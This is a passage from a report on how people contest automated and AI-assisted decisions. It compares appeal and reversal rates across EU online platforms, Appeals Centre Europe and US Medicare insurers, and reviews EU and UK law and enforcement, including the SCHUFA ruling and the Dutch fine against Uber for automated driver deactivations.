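| Original form | 35 | 20 | 10 | 29% |
| Form that needs documents | 12 | 10 | 5 | 42% |
| Appeals drafted by software | 240 | 60 | 30 | 12.5% |

The reversal rate is lower when appeals correct more errors. An organisation could meet a target for a low reversal rate by improving its decisions, making appeals easier, or rejecting valid appeals.

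The bottom row applies only if the organisation can review seven times as many appeals as before. If it can still review only 35 and picks them at random, about 9 will concern wrong results and the reviewer will correct 4 or 5 of those, which is fewer than before anyone had help with writing. Writing tools may also make weak cases read as well as strong ones, and reviewers might then miss more errors. Tools that write appeals would therefore help evaluated people as a group only if organisations could review the extra appeals, or if the tools discouraged people with hopeless cases from filing.

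### Complaints to online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove their content, suspend their account, or leave up something they reported. They can complain to the platform for free, and can also take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions to platforms, which reversed 30% of them.

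Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The platforms gave outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of them. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without giving outcomes.

Reversal rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN, with Snapchat at 11.8%, TikTok at 46.2% and Amazon at 67.1%. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate". But YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes few mistakes, that its reviewers are strict, or that many of its users send weak complaints. SHEIN's high rate could mean that its filters are poor, or that sellers supply missing paperwork after it removes a product.

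We can roughly estimate how often people complain. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight large platforms sent to an EU database during the same half-year. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube decided nearly 38 million complaints in that time, or about six for every hundred decisions on all eight platforms. Some of these complaints would have come from people who wanted a platform to remove something, so the share of removals and suspensions that people contested could be lower.

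All these figures come from the platforms, and Trujillo and colleagues found problems with the data from all eight. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. The records also don't reliably show how many decisions AI made. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research in which X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation but described their decisions in the database as not fully automated.

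The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly send manifestly unfounded complaints, and Maynard counts about 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube alone. That is more than one for every five complaints YouTube decided in the period. Some of those people may well have sent many baseless complaints. But the platform decides which complaints are unfounded, so a person it has wrongly judged several times could lose the means to object.

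### Winning by default

Very few people take a complaint to an independent body after a platform rejects it. Platforms reported 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints they had rejected. According to Maynard, platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. This appears to show that platforms review their own decisions poorly.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests another explanation. The Appeals Centre, one of these independent bodies, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. To review a platform's decision, it asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can decide in the user's favour by default. When the dispute is about a post that the platform left up, the Appeals Centre can instead view the post through a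 link from the user.

| Outcome at Appeals Centre Europe | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which someone looked at the content. Defaults would explain much of the 85.5% if platforms counted them as losses in their own reports. The European Commission reports a lower figure for the first half of 2025, 52% of closed cases.

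A default doesn't show whether the original decision was right. It may not change the decision either, because platforms don't have to follow Appeals Centre Europe's rulings. The Centre says it still doesn't get consistent data on whether they do. After it sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by three campaign groups, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. An "overturned" decision here is often just an independent opinion that the platform was wrong, so these figures don't measure how often appeals changed a result.

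People with suspended accounts fared worst. They sent the Appeals Centre more than 14,000 requests, of which over 5,000 were within its remit, but it received enough material for a review in fewer than 150 cases. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content that had led to the suspension, and sometimes sent only the user's profile text.

An independent reviewer with expertise and no stake in the outcome still can't examine the component in dispute unless the platform supplies it, which is a basic obstacle to contesting an evaluation. When TikTok did supply the post over which a Romanian user had lost their account, the Appeals Centre found that it wasn't hate speech, and TikTok accepted the ruling.

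Filing is free for users, but a decision takes 65 days on average. A photographer in Czechia filed in December 2025 after Facebook removed a picture, and got it back in March 2026. Someone who earns a living from an account could lose more money from a delay like that than from a fee.

### Insurers that refuse treatment

Medicare is the American government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the cover and often must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. If the insurer refuses, the patient or the doctor can appeal.

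KFF, a health policy research organisation, publishes the most useful record. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed, so appeals changed about 9% of all refusals.

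Reversing a refusal helps the patient, but it doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the original request. KFF points out that the request may have lacked necessary documents, which the doctor may have supplied only on appeal. Like the student's drafts or the claimant's new tax record, these documents are evidence that the first decision did not take into account.

KFF's newest analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), found that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The 67% isn't comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because it covers only six large insurers and non-urgent requests, and weights each insurer by its number of members. Kaiser Permanente, which reversed 40%, therefore counts in proportion to its membership, even if few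 of its members appealed. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can work out from these data how many refusals they reversed.

The prospect of outside review may also affect how often insurers reverse their refusals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and the plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic step. Insurers reversed 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care and 43% in marketplace plans. KFF cites a suggestion by the health department's inspector general that insurers examine appeals more carefully when an outsider will check their decisions. This is plausible, but the three programmes also have different patients, rules and services.

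KFF doesn't say how many of these refusals came from AI. It says that insurers use AI to review requests, and suggests that automation helps explain why a typical answer now takes about a day, though a simple rule or a clerk working quickly can also produce a fast answer. These records are good evidence about how people use appeals, but only indirect evidence about appeals against AI.

The government's own programme, traditional Medicare, requires approval for far fewer services. KFF gives its 2022 figures for three of them:

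| Service | Refusals that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Appeals over medical equipment were by far the most likely to succeed, but so few patients appealed that equipment refusals were the least likely to be changed. Patients may have accepted many refusals they could have reversed, or those who appealed may have been the only ones with a strong case. The records don't show which, because nobody re-examined the refusals that patients accepted.

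The records for bans, platforms and insurers look very different side by side:

| Record | Appeals per adverse decision | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per adverse decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bans, first half of 2026 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |
| Four social media platforms, second half of 2025 | About 6% | About 35% | About 2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |

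Appeals changed about 25 times as large a share of decisions in Medicare Advantage as at Anthropic. This ratio doesn't measure how much more often the insurers made mistakes, because the people affected differ. Unlike a banned spammer, a patient who needs an operation has a strong reason to persist and a doctor who can make the case.

### Who appeals and who does not

None of these records list the age, income or education of people who did not appeal, but they contain some clues about what stops people from appealing.

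People appealed 19.9% of refusals by CVS Health in 2024 but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser, according to KFF. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, so its doctors may have less reason to fight it, or may settle disagreements before a formal refusal. Appeals against Kaiser succeeded 51% of the time, the lowest rate of any insurer. If Kaiser's patients had been appealing only the strongest cases, we'd expect a higher success rate.

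Many people may not know that they can take a dispute further. Appeals Centre Europe says that all the platforms it covers need to do more to tell users about bodies like itself. Other people know about the Appeals Centre but can't use it because their disputes are about impersonation or hacked accounts, which it doesn't handle. Its forms are also available in only seven languages, which leaves out many languages spoken in the EU.

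Appealing is easier for organised groups. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the hate speech disputes that the Appeals Centre reviewed, and won 68% of them. A Slovak group, digiQ, won 84%. Such groups know the platforms' rules and can choose which posts to dispute. Like social counsellors, they can also use what they learn about the procedure in many cases.

However, these groups mostly ask platforms to take down other people's posts. Such requests made up 39% of the Appeals Centre's eligible disputes and had the highest success rate, at 63%. Therefore, a large share of the cases in which an independent reviewer found a platform wrong did not help anyone whose own post or account had been removed.

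Fees can also sort people by wealth rather than by the strength of their case. Suppose a school charges £50 to re-mark an essay and refunds the money if the mark goes up. A family that thinks it has a 30% chance of success would expect to lose £35 on average. A rich family may pay anyway, while a poor family with a better chance may decide that it can't risk £50. The school would then get fewer frivolous requests but also correct fewer errors for its poorer students.

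### Whether a better reason leads to a better appeal

People say they want to know which rule they broke and what the evidence is. If contestable explanations work, people who get this information should appeal more often when the decision is wrong and less often when it is right. None of these records shows whether this happens, because organisations don't publish results separately for people given detailed reasons and people given vague ones.

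These records do show that people can win many appeals without arguing about components. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram don't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. According to a report on the finding by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the appeal forms don't appear to let users explain themselves or add evidence. Yet in the second half of 2025, both platforms reversed their original decisions in between 30% and 40% of the complaints they decided.

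If the Commission is right, those users mostly won because a person or software reviewed the post again. A second review can catch a slip, such as a filter misclassifying a breast-cancer leaflet as pornography, but it is less likely to catch an error that depends on something only the user knows. The charity in the earlier example needs to show the council's request for flood warnings, which it can't do if the form has no room for evidence.

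A platform could run a fairly inexpensive experiment to test whether specific reasons help users contest wrong bans. It could tell half of its newly banned users only that they broke the rules, and tell the other half which message broke which rule. Experts who didn't know what each user had been told would then judge a random sample of bans from both halves, including bans that nobody appealed. If the reasons were useful, users who received them would appeal a larger share of the wrong bans but not of the correct ones. The number of appeals alone wouldn't show this, because a clear reason might persuade many users who did break the rules not to appeal.

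In such a test, spammers could use the detailed reasons to learn how to avoid the filter next time. A platform could reduce that risk by excluding bans for spam and fraud from the test.

### Whether reversals improve the system

Correcting the rule or model behind a reversed ban could help everyone else it would have caught. The published records contain little evidence of such corrections.

KFF reports that insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed Medicare Advantage refusals in every year from 2019 to 2024. If insurers had used those reversals to improve their first decisions, we might expect fewer refusals to be overturned on appeal. The consistently high rate is only weak evidence that they didn't, since doctors may have kept leaving documents out of their requests or appealing only strong cases. Some insurers have also reduced the number of refusals by exempting doctors whose requests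 they nearly always approve from having to request approval.

Outsiders can't easily check this, because insurers report totals without saying which treatments they refused or why. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that these insurers refuse requests for care after a hospital stay at substantially higher rates than average. If appeals over one such service succeeded unusually often, it would be worth checking for a faulty rule there. The agency that runs Medicare has begun a pilot to collect data by service and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

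Appeals Centre Europe already publishes something close to this. It disagreed with 65% of the platform removals it reviewed under rules on restricted goods and 48% of those under rules on nudity. A platform could start by looking at how it applies its rules on restricted goods. The campaign groups also use their cases as data. The Appeals Centre sent examples from these cases to the European Commission and national regulators for a report on systemic risks, such as hate speech in Slovak that automated filters miss.

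OpenAI says that human raters periodically check its classifiers and that it uses the results to find and fix weaknesses. Such checks can find errors that nobody appealed, if the sample includes them.

A count of successful appeals can miss people when a company corrects an error for everyone affected. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user called vrbarros thought that Google's software had mistaken several simultaneous chats for a bot's activity. A reply said that an automated process was restoring all the accounts affected in the past week. The thread doesn't identify the author of the reply or give the number of accounts. If the reply was accurate, people got their accounts back without having to appeal.

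## What laws require and what enforcement cases show

When a school wrongly fails a student, she may depend on its goodwill for a review unless the law entitles her to one. Three legal duties in the European Union are relevant to her case: two in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. They protect different people under different conditions, and none gives anyone an explicit right to dispute a sub-score.

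### Three duties and whom they protect

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the decision-makers overseeing them can interpret an output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. Those decision-makers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The main high-risk uses, listed in Annex III, include marking students' work, screening job applicants, evaluating employees, and assessing eligibility for credit or public benefits. The teacher in the essay example would therefore have to be able to change the mark.

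Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about her on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she thinks harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken" (RGPD, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The article excludes critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right (*Article 86*). It doesn't entitle her to have the decision changed.

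Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An organisation that relies on a law must follow the safeguards in that law.

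| | AI Act, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 22(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Mainly the evaluated person, by empowering the decision-maker | Evaluated person | Evaluated person |
| What it provides | Power to disregard, override or reverse an output | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Human intervention, a chance to respond, and a right to contest |
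| Does it apply if a human really decides? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Date for the systems discussed here | 2 December 2027 | Probably the same in practice | 25 May 2018 |

The AI Act's duties for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, which suggests that it is postponed too, although someone could argue that it applies sooner because it is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies. The Polish news site Dziennik.pl advises people to rely on the GDPR and other existing laws until the new date.

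The third row of the table shows a gap in Article 22's protection. If the teacher reads the essay and makes her own decision, the decision isn't solely automated, so the student can't contest it under Article 22(3) and has to rely on the school's appeal procedure or national law. An organisation can therefore take its decisions outside Article 22 by adding a human reviewer with real influence, even one who introduces more errors than she corrects.

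### Whether anyone can dispute the parts

Article 22(3) lets a person contest "the decision" but does not mention the facts, scores or rules behind it. Article 14 is no more specific. A developer could apparently comply by giving the teacher the total mark, a way to interpret it and a button to reject it, even if she could not correct one score and see a new total.

Article 16 of the GDPR comes closer. It lets people correct inaccurate personal data, so the benefit claimant could have the agency replace an outdated income figure. But this right is of limited use against a judgement. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, about an accountancy exam in Ireland, the EU Court of Justice ruled under an earlier privacy law that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. The candidate could seek a correction if someone had mixed up the scripts, or if the comments didn't accurately record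 the examiner's evaluation. He couldn't use the right to correct wrong answers after the exam.

This reasoning doesn't much help the student whose paragraph the software misread. Her school could say that there is nothing to correct, because the 1 accurately records what the software concluded.

Article 86 might at least let her see the 1. Dziennik.pl argues that a vague reference to "a statistical model" wouldn't be enough, although she couldn't demand the source code. The consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that these explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. That would be a sensible purpose for Article 86, but its wording requires only an explanation.

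Developers who connect each component to the result and let people dispute it are therefore doing more than these articles explicitly require.

### When the score counts as the decision

Often one company scores people and another makes decisions about them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman, and a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but wouldn't disclose the weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

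If that argument had succeeded, the woman could not have obtained an explanation of her score. The lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as making a decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

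The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score probably counts as the decision. If it refuses 60, something else seems to matter too, but the Court didn't set a cut-off between the two.

This legal question is about how closely final decisions follow the score, so an override log is more useful for answering it than for judging accuracy. But a test based only on that gives banks a reason to override scores at random, since doing so might keep them outside Article 22. A bank whose staff rightly accept an excellent model's scores could still fall under it. To avoid this, a court would also have to ask what staff consider when they depart from a score.

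### What an explanation must let a person do

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency had assessed her. She relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

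The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so an algorithm or a long description of every step would not be enough. The Court connected this to Article 22(3), since a person needs to understand an automated decision before she can respond to it or contest it. If an agency claims some information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

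This is the strongest legal support for the idea that explanations should help people object. A list of weights like the one in the holiday-rental interviews might well fail the Court's test if the homeowner can't tell from it what the system did with her data.

However, the Court also said that it could be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. The agency might say that the operator would have accepted her if her recorded income had been €200 higher. That helps her contest the decision if the agency has her income wrong. If the figure is right but the agency gives income too much weight, the explanation mainly tells her what would have to change for the operator to accept her. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that such an explanation doesn't prove the decision wrong, so an agency could satisfy the Court without giving her much basis for a challenge.

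### Uber's suspended drivers

The largest fine so far under Article 22 concerns Uber's automated deactivation of drivers' accounts. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them, and deactivated a driver's account if it detected possible fraud or the ratings were too low. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the Dutch data protection authority as saying, "There was no human assessment here."

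Uber's software could flag suspected fraud if it inferred that a driver had taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, or had accepted a trip without intending to complete it (Sterling, Reuters, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, while low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

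The case began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the CNIL in 2020. It then moved to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the fine covers the automated decisions and Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about them. PPC Land calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, a little under half the legal maximum.

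Uber disputes the decision and has appealed, and there is no final court ruling yet. In a statement reported in WPXI's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, Uber says that the authority examined policies the company dropped years ago, and that its safeguards include human review and a chance to appeal. Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

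The authority's deputy chair said a human should have looked at the decisions first. Uber's point about appeals doesn't fully address this objection, because a suspended driver who wins an appeal a week later has still lost a week's income.

But having a human review the case before a suspension may not help much either. Suppose the software flags a driver for a detour she took because police had closed a road. If the reviewer sees only a map of the route and a fare 40% higher than expected, he will probably approve the suspension. To catch the mistake, he needs the driver's explanation and some way to check it, such as a record of road closures.

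Uber could have added reviewers who approved each flag in a few seconds, but such nominal review is unlikely to satisfy the law, according to the National Law Review. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority took a similar view in draft guidance in March 2025, stating that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must do so when necessary. Neither standard requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

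If the decision is upheld on appeal, it will establish that Uber let software cut off drivers' income without human review, but not how many of those drivers had done nothing wrong. The authority didn't have to find out, because Uber could have broken the rule even if every driver it suspended had cheated. The authority hasn't published the number of drivers affected, and the 171 complainants aren't a representative sample of them. The published accounts also don't show how often drivers who challenged their suspensions with Uber got their accounts back.

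Enforcement also took six years from complaint to fine, longer than most suspended drivers could have waited for an income. The Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

A lack of fines is even weaker evidence that a company treats people properly. According to PPC Land, the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of its data protection cases between 2018 and 2023. A company that has never been fined may let people contest its decisions, or it may just not have attracted a regulator's attention.

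### More automation in Britain, more human decisions on platforms

Britain has made it easier to automate decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets an organisation rely on its "legitimate interests", a broader ground than the EU's exceptions, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). But the organisation must tell people about its automated decisions and let them contest those decisions, including through human review. The law firm warns that Uber's process wouldn't necessarily have been legal in Britain.

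The British approach relies more on people objecting after a decision. That is reasonable only if they know about the decision, can get help and have a good chance of getting an error corrected.

The EU may move in the same direction. A European Commission proposal from November 2025 would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It was still a proposal when the Dutch authority fined Uber. In PPC Land's view, the case would have looked different under the proposed text.

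The EU has adopted stricter rules, however, for people who work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must also give written reasons for the decision and, if the worker asks for a review, reply in writing within two weeks. These rights cover decisions that software supports or makes alone, so adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the right to contest. The review procedure excludes some people who count as business users under another EU law.

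The Directive also requires a platform whose decision infringed a worker's rights to correct it or pay compensation, and to take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, which can include changing the software. If the driver who went around the closed road won her case, Uber might have to add road closures to its fraud checks. This requirement comes closer than the other laws to the second half of premise 5, that a correction should improve later evaluations. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, so there is no enforcement record to show whether platforms comply.

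Colorado was still working out such details in late 2026. On 6 October, its Department of Law published an interim draft of rules under the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, sent the department a comment on the draft and summarises her comment in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*.

Thornhill imagines an employer who tells a rejected applicant that it considered "employment information". The applicant can't check or challenge that. If the employer says that its records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, she can check whether the four months is correct, whether the employer counted the right jobs, and whether the requirement makes sense.

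She also proposes protecting people from avoidable harm during a review and recording what the reviewer considered. The record would help others tell a careful review from a perfunctory one. These are her own suggestions, and she doesn't claim that Colorado's law already requires all of them.

### Putting the rights into practice

A legal right to contest a decision does little for people who don't know they have it. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

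The people who have to implement these rights also disagree about what the rights mean. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), a study of public-sector AI, reports interviews with 14 experts from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, then discussed a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the viewpoints of the agency and of a fictional claimant it had flagged.

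Most of the experts grouped the explanation cards in similar ways, under headings such as transparency. They split up the contestation cards much more, under headings such as control, appeals, correction and auditing. Some knew about appeals and redress but had never come across the term "contestability" or the design research on it. So if a lawyer and an engineer agree that a benefits system must be contestable, the lawyer might write an appeal clause while the engineer adds a slider.

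The laws don't settle this, because they grant rights without specifying the system features needed to fulfil them. One expert who had helped write the EU's ethics guidelines for AI admitted that the group had adopted explainability as a principle even though it "wasn't really possible 100%". Another pointed out in 2025 that nobody had implemented the AI Act yet. The postponement has since given organisations another 16 months to comply with the duties for Annex III systems.

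The experts also worried that if public institutions made decisions easy to contest, they would be "submerged by requests and contestation", as one put it. This is a real problem for an agency with few reviewers, but it could also become an excuse for keeping the procedure obscure. An agency that receives more valid objections than it can handle needs to fix its software as well as hire more reviewers.

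Participants in Schmude and colleagues' study thought that collective action, such as a class action, was a better way than individual appeals to challenge a flaw that affects many people, but that EU law hadn't developed it enough. They also doubted that explanations and appeals could do much when an agency had deliberately designed a system to punish people.

These are the views of 14 people, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, about a fictional claimant. The interviews help explain why a right may fail in practice, but not how often it does.
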